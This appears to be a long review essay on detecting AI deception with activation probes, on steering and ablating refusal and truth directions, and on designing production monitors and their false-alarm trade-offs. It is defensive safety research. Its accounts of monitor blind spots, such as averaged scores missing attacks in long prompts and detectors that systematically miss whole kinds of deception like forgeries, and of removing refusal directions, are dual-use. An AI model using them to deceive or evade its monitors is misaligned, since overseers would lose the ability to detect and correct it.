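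Adding kinds of lie to the training data does not always help. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three to a probe's training data, then tested it on four kinds of deception that were not in that data. No single addition was best on all four, and the mixture was not best on any. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results for Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which was tested on kinds that were in its training data. Moustafa and colleagues' mixture was also no larger than their single-kind sets, so it had fewer examples of each kind.

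Most of Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. The researchers conclude that the model represents this kind of lie as the inverse of a fabrication. But the probes might instead have learned some feature of wording or obedience that goes with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other, as in the game with allies and rivals.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gave lie detectors access to different numbers of a model's layers. Access to more layers did not always improve detection of unfamiliar kinds of lie. A possible explanation is that the additional layers mostly supplied cues specific to the lies in the training data.

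### Lies without instructions

Most of these experiments used prompts that instructed the model to lie, but safety researchers worry about models deceiving without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive. Others gave it only a motive, and another language model judged whether its replies to those prompts were honest.

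A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while one trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Both probes should have failed if the two kinds of deception had nothing in common. An instructed-deception probe can rely partly on traces of the instruction, which are missing when the model deceives unprompted. The spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. These values are close to 0.5, which in the earlier calculation meant that the common and separate shifts were equally large.

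Probes transferred less well between settings when they had to distinguish fabrication from omission than when they only had to detect deception. A three-way probe trained on spontaneous replies correctly labelled all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. A three-way probe trained on instructed replies correctly labelled only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions, although it recognised almost every honest reply. A general shift in scores between the two settings could account for some of these errors. Luikham also trained the two-way and three-way probes at different points in the text, which may also affect the comparison.

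### Role-play and false alarms

Role-play prompts can inflate a deception probe's scores. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history, with an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair of subjects. However, all the lies came from one template that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from plain questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a single concept of deception than the scores suggest, because the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as Nyoma acknowledges.

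von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue. They had three models play fifteen characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the characters' answers with those of the ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character. A probe made by much the same recipe as Natarajan and colleagues' generic one fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

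They also trained a new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. To separate truth from obedience, they included cases in which the model had been told to give the wrong answer. This probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with the shared one. Its training data contained no flat-earthers or physicians, so the improvement did not come from covering more kinds of lie. But the probe detects statements that contradict what the assistant would normally say, and the experiment did not test omissions or misleading truths.

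Some apparent failures of deception probes may be correct results. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to make anyone believe something false. In one example it gives from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model seems to treat the prompt as an exercise in writing fiction. A detector of deceptive intent should perhaps not flag such examples, even though the benchmark counts them as lies. Five of Natarajan and colleagues' ten test sets come from MASK.

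Natarajan and colleagues found a false alarm of the opposite kind. They asked the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. The generic probe may have detected that the answer broke with the role, just as von Klinski and colleagues' other probes detected disobedience.

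### Three ways to read the results

Deception could be several unrelated concepts, overlapping concepts, some broad and some narrow, or one concept that existing training data samples poorly. Each possibility would lead to different test results.

| Possibility | Train on one kind, test on another | Train on several kinds, test on a new one | Erase the directions that work for every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
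| One concept, poorly sampled | Fails if the training data contain a misleading cue | Improves as misleading cues cancel out | No kind can be detected |
| Several unrelated concepts | Fails | Fails | Each kind can still be detected |
| Concepts at several grains | Works between related kinds | Works in part | Each kind can still be detected, and some kinds still transfer to each other |

The hypothesis that different kinds of lying are unrelated concepts fits the evidence worst. It cannot easily explain why probes transfer among the five kinds of truth, or why training a probe on five sets of lies helps it detect lies in a sixth.

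The case for a single, badly sampled concept is strongest for plain falsehood, where von Klinski and colleagues repaired a probe by removing misleading cues. Hollinsworth and colleagues' broad detectors, which also caught agents with hidden side tasks, targeted statements the model believed to be false too. But a single concept does not explain why, after one kind of truth was erased, probes could still detect some other kinds and transfer between them.

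Overlapping concepts fit the erasure results best and would explain why Luikham's directions were only half alike. Two groups of directions can cover some of the same kinds of truth without either group containing the other, so a tree would misrepresent them, as it would a latent for forged invoices. This explanation is the hardest to refute, because any pattern of partial transfer fits some arrangement of overlapping concepts. Most of its support comes from statements that are simply true or false, and nobody has applied the same erasure tests to white lies, bluffs and forgeries.

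### Whether a human typology describes the model

People classify lies partly by their purpose and social setting. A white lie spares someone's feelings, while a backstabber says different things to different people. A network may produce both kinds of lie in much the same way, by suppressing accurate information and writing something else. Its training data also discusses white lies at length, so it could represent them as a topic without using a separate process to tell them. The human categories are therefore a hypothesis about the model that needs evidence from probes.

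Natarajan and colleagues' results give the typology only limited support. They grouped the probes into five clusters by how they scored the same replies, and one cluster held all seven harmless controls. The scores of six deception probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. By this measure, there are far fewer than sixteen kinds of deception. The counterfeiting probe formed its own cluster, although its instruction was to make up sources and evidence, and the forgery instruction was to fabricate details and evidence. Most people would group those two together, so either the model represents a distinction that people do not make, or the probes are responding to small differences in wording.

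Al Zami and colleagues used a control that could help show whether an improvement comes from covering a missing kind of lie. They had added ten roles to an existing set, including four characters who deny knowing things they know, and the average AUROC on Llama rose by 0.101. For the control, they built similar directions from randomly chosen characters and then added more random characters. About one in six of these directions gained at least as much, so they could not attribute the original improvement to the new kind of lie.

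The same approach would work for the sixteen kinds of deception. Researchers could write ten differently worded pairs of instructions for each kind, train a probe on each pair and compare the probes' scores on the same replies. They could then shuffle the pairs into sixteen arbitrary groups and repeat the comparison. If the white-lie probes agreed with each other more than the probes in an arbitrary group did, the category of white lies would correspond to something in the model's activations. If they did not, the count of sixteen would only reflect how many instructions the researchers chose to write.

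## Intervention experiments on refusal and truthfulness

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a lie, but not that the model uses that information. Biologists have a similar problem, because how organisms look doesn't establish how they function. One way to address it is a crossing experiment, in which they mate individuals from two groups and check whether the offspring are healthy and fertile. If the groups are separate reproductive units, crosses between them should produce fewer healthy, fertile offspring than crosses within them.

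### Crossing experiments in plants

Many botanists have suspected that plant species are merely human inventions. *The nature of plant species* (Rieseberg, Wood and Baack, 2006) tested this suspicion against published data. It started with 218 studies that had grouped plants or animals by overall similarity. Among genera with at least five named species, 83% of the plant genera and 88% of the animal genera contained separate clusters. But about half of the named species did not match a single cluster, usually because taxonomists had divided one cluster into several species.

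The researchers then looked for crossing experiments on the same plants and calculated a crossability index:

$$\text{crossability} = \frac{\text{average success of crosses between two groups}}{\text{average success of crosses within the groups}}$$

If 90% of crosses within the groups succeed but only 45% of crosses between them, the index is 0.5. A cluster counted as reproductively independent only if its index was clearly low, typically below 0.8, in every cross with another group. In the 37 sets of related plants with both kinds of data, 75% of the clusters and 71% of the named species passed this test, so similarity was a fairly good guide to function.

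Some of the clusters that failed may still be separate units, because the index measures only barriers that act after mating. A botanist who moves pollen by hand bypasses the earlier ones. *Eco-Geography and Phenology Are the Major Drivers of Reproductive Isolation* reports that habitat and flowering time do most to keep royal iris species apart, while barriers after pollination have little or no effect. In *Strong reproductive isolation despite occasional hybridization*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2016) studied two rhododendron species that sometimes hybridise. Barriers before fertilisation again mattered more than later ones, partly because individual pollinators tended to keep to one species.

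The same limitation may explain why, in a larger survey by Rieseberg and colleagues, 70% of plant species passed the crossing test but only 39% of animal species did. Many animal species stay separate by choosing mates of their own kind, and a test of hybrid fertility does not measure that choice.

### What an intervention tests

Researchers can test whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour by adding it to a model's activations (steering) and seeing whether the behaviour appears. They can test whether it is necessary by removing it and seeing whether the behaviour stops. If two directions belong to one unit, adding either should have the same effect, and removing one should also stop the behaviour associated with the other. Researchers use random directions as a control, since a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour.

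In normal use, earlier layers determine whether a direction is active. Steering adds the direction directly, so it tests only how later layers respond. Two directions could therefore have the same effect once active even if quite different requests activate them. Similarly, two irises that flower in different months may produce fertile seed when a botanist crosses them by hand.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

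Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controlled whether chat models refused harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction also accounts for models not complying for other reasons. They used eleven categories of prompts from four existing datasets. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contained prompts that requested things the model could not do, or treated it as a person with a body and a past. Another two contained prompts that were incomplete or had no determinate answer. The last contained harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models sometimes refuse by mistake.

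For each category, the researchers measured the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on prompts in that category. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from 0.92, between hate speech and crime, to slightly below zero, between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. When the researchers measured the same category twice with different prompts, the similarity between the two directions was usually 0.95 or more, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between categories.

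Hierarchical clustering divided the directions into two groups, one for the safety and policy categories and one for requests that were impossible, incomplete or indeterminate. The safety category from one dataset joined the safety categories from the others, so the division did not simply follow the source of the prompts. Subject matter does not explain the division either, because every category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all eleven.

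A typical cosine similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal component than it might seem, because ten of the eleven directions start from the average activation of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the two category averages are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is exactly 0.5, even if the categories have nothing in common except that neither is the harmless pool. Testing whether the directions share a function requires interventions.

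### Many directions with one effect

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each direction and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. The directions therefore worked much like a single control that increases refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in the other two models. It had a weaker effect than the others in Llama 3 8B and hardly changed how often Qwen 7B refused.

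The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Another language model sorted the steered refusals by stated reason, and the table shows the results for six of the directions in Gemma.

| Direction added | Cosine similarity to the crime direction | Harmless prompts refused, moderate steering | Harmless prompts refused, strong steering | Most common reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
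| Help with crimes | 1 | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 0.48 | 69% | 96% | Inability (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 66% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 47% | 88% | Unclear request (76%) |

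When asked how to steal money from an old woman, Gemma might answer that theft is wrong, that it has no body to steal with, or that it does not understand. A researcher who records only whether Gemma refuses would count one unit here, but recording the reasons as well would give at least three. The reasons differed less clearly in the other two models. In Qwen, for example, the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

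Joad and colleagues also tested whether the stated reason for a refusal simply followed the subject of the prompts. They rewrote the prompts in some categories to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then measured new directions and steered Gemma with them. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 of 50 steered refusals cited inability, compared with 6 of 50 without steering. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals raised the number of such refusals by only four to seven, which could be chance, and two others had no measurable effect.

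### What strong steering can hide

A refusal rate cannot rise above 100%, so directions that push hard enough towards refusal will look the same. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply without steering, and that each unit of steering raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 along one direction and by 2 along another. After one unit, the model refuses 73% of the time with the first direction and 88% with the second. After five units, it refuses 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, and a test with 100 prompts would not distinguish these rates.

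The results for Gemma follow this pattern. Across the eleven directions, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 47% to 100% with moderate steering and from 88% to 100% with strong steering. Joad and colleagues describe the directions' effects as different at moderate strength and converging at high strength.

Two directions could produce different curves by acting on the same mechanism with different force, so different curves alone do not show that there are several mechanisms. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each direction until all produce the same number of refusals on harmful prompts, then compare refusals on harmless ones. Joad and colleagues' published figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Five of the directions reached a refusal rate of 98% on harmful prompts at one of the strengths tested. At those strengths, the model refused between 65% and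 88% of the harmless prompts. This suggests that some directions distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than others. But the match at 98% depends on two prompts out of 100, so an experiment at lower refusal rates would be more convincing.

### Why adding and removing give different answers

Refusal looks less unified when directions are removed than when they are used for steering. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions left at least 85% of refusals in place on a test set that mixed all the categories. Removing another direction, also derived from safety prompts, eliminated most safety refusals, but between 34% and 45% of refusals remained in each of the four categories for impossible, incomplete and indeterminate requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals in these four categories rely partly on components outside the safety direction.

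The earlier calculation for kinds of lie, with a common shift and separate ones, shows how both results could arise even with a common component. For refusal, suppose the common part, g, makes the model refuse, while each category's own part, s, affects only the wording. All the parts are again perpendicular, with length 1. Adding either direction adds the same amount of g, so both raise the refusal rate equally. But removing the first category's direction from an activation that contains the second gives

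$$(g + s_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(g + s_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}g + s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_1$$

Half of the common part remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. So a refusal that survives removal could have a separate cause, as Joad and colleagues suggest, or a shared cause that the intervention only weakened.

Later layers can also make different directions equivalent by ignoring most of what distinguishes them. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the effect of a small intervention as a product of three factors:

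$$\text{effect} \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

Here v is the direction added, and Jv is the resulting change in the model's scores for each next token. The list r marks the tokens that express the concept, such as "cannot" for refusal. The standard deviations (σ) and the correlation give more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The first factor measures how much the direction changes the output. The second measures how much the context allows the concept to become more likely, and the third measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

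Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models and found that the output was sensitive only to a part of the activation space equivalent to about 23 to 47 dimensions, roughly 1% of the total. Two refusal directions could therefore differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still have nearly the same effect. The sensitive part also changes from one text to another, and a direction that promotes a concept in one context can suppress it in another, so two directions with equal effects on one set of prompts may have different effects on others.

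### A core of shared latents

SAEs are another way to look for a common component. Joad and colleagues used existing dictionaries of 16,384 latents for three layers of Gemma. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often they fired on prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered, then kept the top 1,000. In each layer, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all eleven lists. The rest appeared on only some lists and often had narrower subjects, such as threatening messages or requests to translate audio.

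The researchers describe a reusable core of latents with specialised ones around it, which would make different refusal directions different mixtures of largely the same latents. When they rebuilt each direction from its highest-ranked latents, the rebuilt directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. Steering along the average direction of ten of these latents also raised refusal rates, much more consistently than steering with ten random latents.

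The almost 900 shared latents probably overstate the size of the core. The researchers recorded activations at a single token, just before the model's reply. If only slightly more than 1,000 latents ever fire more often on refused prompts at that token, every list of 1,000 would contain mostly the same ones, however weakly they were connected to refusal. Together, the lists for a layer contained only about 1,200 different latents, which is consistent with this concern. Comparing shorter lists would test whether the overlap is as large among the latents that best distinguish refusals.

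The labels of the latents are also uncertain. Joad and colleagues asked a language model to label each latent from the texts on which it fired most strongly. The language model gave one latent a label about communications that harm the public when the texts came from all the categories, but a label about unsupported types of media when they came from requests beyond a model's abilities. The latent may be a general refusal latent, or it may respond to something the two sets of texts share that neither label describes.

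### Counting the directions that control refusal

Another approach is to count how many directions a researcher needs to control a behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably produce the behaviour when added and stop it when removed, with little further improvement from using more. The paper measures this number in two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

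One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests in both models, although different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. When the researchers instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals, and the directions for safety refusal had little effect on them. This supports Joad and colleagues' view that safety refusals and other refusals depend on partly separate components.

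However, the two measurements are not quite comparable. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from activations on requests, before any reply, and the general directions from activations at the end of finished replies. The general directions may therefore represent text that contains a refusal rather than the process that led to it. If so, the failure of five directions would not show that the process is complicated.

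*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found continuous ranges of directions that all affect refusal, forming cones of up to five dimensions. It also showed that even perpendicular directions can influence each other in later layers. The cones are compatible with a steering dimensionality of one, because any one direction is enough even if many work.

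### Steering along truth directions

Experiments on truthfulness gave different results. Ying and colleagues used their erasure method to find fourteen specific truth directions and one general direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model along each direction and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

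The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely rather than making the correct one more likely.

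If the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest, it could help detect falsehoods without being a unit that the model computes with. Their other explanation is that the test contained only factual questions, which suited most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophantic lies. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did. A test on sycophancy might therefore reverse the ranking.

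The contrast with refusal may arise partly because refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases, whatever the reason for them, so many internal causes can produce the same easily counted result. True answers share no such phrases. To make a model more truthful, an intervention has to favour different names for different questions, which may be too much for a single fixed direction. The experiments also used different measures. Joad and colleagues counted refusals under steering strong enough to affect nearly every reply, while Ying and colleagues measured small changes in probability. Counting the wrong answers that became right would have shown little difference between the general and specific truth directions.

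### Whether causal evidence should outrank similarity

An intervention is better evidence than a similarity score for claims about what a model uses. A direction can be an excellent detector and still have no effect when used for steering. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that, across several model families and sizes, probe directions detected hallucination (a model stating something false as fact) well but corrected none of the errors when used for steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares a direction that detects hallucination with one used to intervene on it and finds cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. It also finds that many directions in the same subspace detect hallucination, so there is no single detector direction.

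Even so, probes can sometimes be trained to steer a model better while still detecting a concept accurately. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the part of the activation space to which the output is sensitive. Compared with ordinary probes, these improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lost only 3% in detection accuracy. Ordinary probes had evidently relied on directions that carried information about the concept but had little influence on the output.

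The case for always ranking causal evidence first is weaker. A failed intervention may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong direction, strength or context. A successful one may push the model into a state it never reaches without intervention. Steering experiments also don't measure what normally activates a direction. If requests for help with crimes and incomplete requests activate different directions that both lead to refusal, the model distinguishes between them before it refuses, even if later layers process them the same way.

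Causal evidence also depends on which effect a researcher measures. In Gemma, the same interventions suggest one kind of refusal if researchers measure whether the model refuses, and several if they measure the reason it gives. Measuring similarity also requires a choice of which traits to compare. But once researchers agree on an outcome, an intervention can show that a proposed grouping is wrong, for example if two directions in the same group have opposite effects. A similarity score cannot show this, because it does not predict what the model will do.

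## Choosing the grain of a concept monitor

Anyone who deploys a monitor has to choose a grain, even if the network has no natural one. AI companies already run monitors that read activations, so their developers have had to decide which categories to watch for, how many false alarms to accept and what should happen after an alarm.

### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers' preferred probe was about as accurate as a language model that reads the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because a probe reuses activations that the model already computes. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends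 the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, and those above a threshold go to a separate classifier that reads the text. The final score is a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

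Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cybersecurity cascade that starts with a broad probe. The probe flags anything "cyber related", harmful or not, and a classifier then decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model answers the blocked requests.

Reflection AI built a probe for agents that use software tools on long tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions. Another language model had labelled the passages by working through a fixed set of policy questions. It labelled a passage only if every plausible route through the questions led to the same answer, so the detection rate covers only passages with clear answers.

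The consequences of a false alarm depend partly on how the monitor connects to the model. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live systems, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop a reply, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. A false alarm from an inline probe interrupts a user, while one from an asynchronous probe may only take up a reviewer's time.

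These monitors mainly look for people misusing a model, which a human or a second model can usually recognise by reading the text. Deception is harder to recognise this way because a lie can look exactly like an honest mistake. The engineering should carry over to deception monitors, but the accuracy figures may not.

### Combining scores across a long text

A monitor also has a grain in time, because it has to combine thousands of token scores into one decision. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, some of which contained a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code.

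| How the probe combined token scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 learned detectors | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The probes also differed in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect. Averaging over a whole text dilutes the signal from a short harmful request until it disappears. Taking the highest score lets any single token raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1% for a text of 10,000 tokens and about 59% for a text of 900,000. Averaging over short windows mostly avoids both problems, because it dilutes a short request less and a single odd token no longer triggers an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues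 smooth their probe's scores for the second reason.

The averaging probe missed only 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but nearly every attack in long ones. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have discovered this failure.

### SAE latents as detectors

An SAE latent could serve as a detector without labelled examples, but when labels are available, probes usually do at least as well. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the benchmark SAEBench, in which simple classifiers trained directly on activations often matched or beat those that used SAE latents. They see discovery as the main advantage of SAEs, since an SAE can find a pattern that nobody thought to label. A team could therefore use latents to find candidate kinds of deception, then collect examples of each kind and train probes on them.

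A latent's label is weak evidence of what it detects. A latent may be labelled "deception" because it fired on crime novels and news reports about fraud. It could then fire when a user asks about a famous swindler but not when the model itself lies to reach a goal. Before relying on such a latent, a team should test it on transcripts in which the model is known to have lied without being told to.

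Even a correctly labelled latent can have gaps because of absorption, as in the earlier two-feature example. Martin-Linares and Ling describe a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once other latents cover those. Gaps like this are worse for a monitor than random misses. Suppose one detector misses a random 10% of deceptive acts, while another misses only forged documents, but misses all of them. If forgeries make up 10% of the deceptive acts in the test set, both detectors catch 90%. But if an agent then forges five documents, the first detector has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing all five, while the second is certain to miss them all.

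Checking the same behaviour repeatedly makes up for random misses but not for a systematic gap. Developers can look for such gaps by reporting detection separately for each kind of deception in the test set and giving the worst result as much weight as the average. This can reveal gaps only for the kinds of deception included in the tests.

### The cost of splitting

Replacing one broad probe with several narrow ones can close known gaps, but each additional probe can raise false alarms of its own. Suppose a monitor checks a million exchanges, nearly all of them honest. A broad probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest exchanges raises about 10,000 false alarms. If ten narrow probes each wrongly flag 0.5%, independently of one another, the share of honest exchanges that at least one of them flags is

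$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

which is about 49,000 false alarms. To keep the total at 10,000, each narrow probe would have to run at

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{1/10} \approx 0.1\%$$

| Monitor | False-alarm rate of each probe | False alarms per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| One broad probe | 1% | 10,000 |
| Ten narrow probes, independent errors | 0.5% | 49,000 |
| Ten narrow probes, independent errors | 0.1% | 10,000 |
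| Ten narrow probes, errors always on the same exchanges | 0.5% | 5,000 |

Real probes will fall between full independence and full overlap. Six of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes had highly correlated scores, so their false alarms probably overlap a good deal. But the more the probes overlap, the less reason there is to have ten of them.

The 39,000 extra false alarms are worthwhile only if the narrow probes catch enough additional deception. Suppose 1,000 of the million exchanges are deceptive, and the broad probe catches 600 of them while the narrow set catches 800. Each additional catch comes with about 195 additional false alarms, so the narrow set is worthwhile only if missing a deception is more than 195 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If deception were ten times rarer, the threshold would be 1,950.

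When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they counted an increase of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic as heavily as an increase of ten points in missed attacks. By their weighting, the ten probes would have to improve detection by 39 points to make up for their extra 3.9 points of false alarms, but in the example they improve it by only 20.

The alternative is to hold false alarms at 10,000 and run each narrow probe at 0.1%, but a stricter threshold also catches fewer lies. If honest and deceptive scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of deceptive cases caught is

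$$\Phi(d - z)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d is the gap between the average deceptive and honest scores, in standard deviations, and z is the threshold's distance above the honest average. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, z is 2.33, and for 0.1% it is 3.09. A narrow probe must therefore separate its own kind of deception by an extra 0.76 standard deviations just to catch as much of it as the broad probe does. If the broad probe catches half, this means raising the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.986.

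Natarajan and colleagues measured a smaller gain than this, from an average AUROC of 0.689 for the generic probe to 0.797 for the best specialised ones. Under the same normal assumption, the table shows how much deception a probe with each of these averages would catch.

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1% | 5% |
| Specialised, running alone | 1% | 12% |
| Specialised, one of ten | 0.1% | 3% |

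An organisation worried about one particular kind of deception would do better with the specialised probe. If it has to run ten probes within the same limit on false alarms, the matching probe catches less than the generic one would. The other nine might catch some of what the matching probe misses. If each were as good as the generic probe and their errors were independent, the whole set would catch about 10%. Correlated probes would add less, but their false alarms would overlap too, so each could use a looser threshold. Score distributions rarely follow a normal curve far from the average. A developer therefore has to measure detection on real traffic at an acceptable false-alarm rate, because an AUROC also reflects performance at unacceptable rates.

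False alarms from splitting a concept across several probes matter much less if a second check reviews what the probes flag. Ten independent probes that each flag 0.5% of traffic would together flag 4.9%, less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe already passes to its classifier. If the classifier clears nearly all the false alarms, few users will notice them.

### Five lessons from taxonomy

Taxonomists have long had to act on uncertain divisions, and some of their habits could help people who build monitors.

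Conservation law uses units chosen for a purpose. The United States Endangered Species Act covers subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates as well as whole species. For example, it protects the southern resident killer whales of the Pacific Northwest, although killer whales as a whole are not listed. Officials can list a population without deciding whether it is itself a species. They ask whether it is separate from the rest of its species and whether losing it would matter to the species.

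In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic similarly sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign), mainly by how much each helps attackers or defenders. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because the company considers work on compiled programs more typical of attackers. Even if the network represents the two tasks similarly, the developer has a reason to separate them.

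A useful category also has to be detectable. Penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, is legitimate if the owner has agreed. A probe cannot detect whether the owner agreed if nothing in the conversation reveals it. Choosing categories by purpose is sound advice for monitors, but some useful distinctions will need information from outside the network, such as proof of the user's identity.

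Another habit is to trust divisions that different methods agree on. *How to fail at species delimitation* (2013) recommends applying many methods to the same data, because each makes simplifying assumptions that may not hold for a particular group of organisms. At least one division of refusal passes this test. Clustering the directions, steering along them and removing them all gave some support for separating safety refusals from refusals of impossible or unclear requests, even though the two kinds share a core of latents. No division of deception has comparable support, since the human typology and the correlations between probe scores produce different groups.

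Agreement between methods is weak evidence for a category if the methods share a fault. For example, two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty can absorb the same cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a text classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. So a developer should look for agreement between methods when deciding which categories to use, but a running monitor benefits from detectors that make different mistakes.

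Taxonomists also keep a fixed reference example for each species name, called a type, which is usually a preserved specimen in a museum. If they later split the species, the name stays with the part that includes the type. When taxonomists split the giraffe into separate species, the northern giraffe kept the name *Giraffa camelopardalis* because they had tied that name to animals from Sudan. The type does not have to be typical of the species, and it does not show where the species ends.

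A monitor needs something similar, because a latent's index in one dictionary doesn't identify the same latent in another. Martin-Linares and Ling tried carrying over the latents. They repeatedly trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, kept the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token, and froze their encoder weights for the next round. In the end, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. This method preserves some categories from one dictionary to the next, but each round started with the previous round's weights, so the surviving latents were not rediscovered independently. The frozen weights also wouldn't simply transfer to a different network, because its activations have different coordinates.

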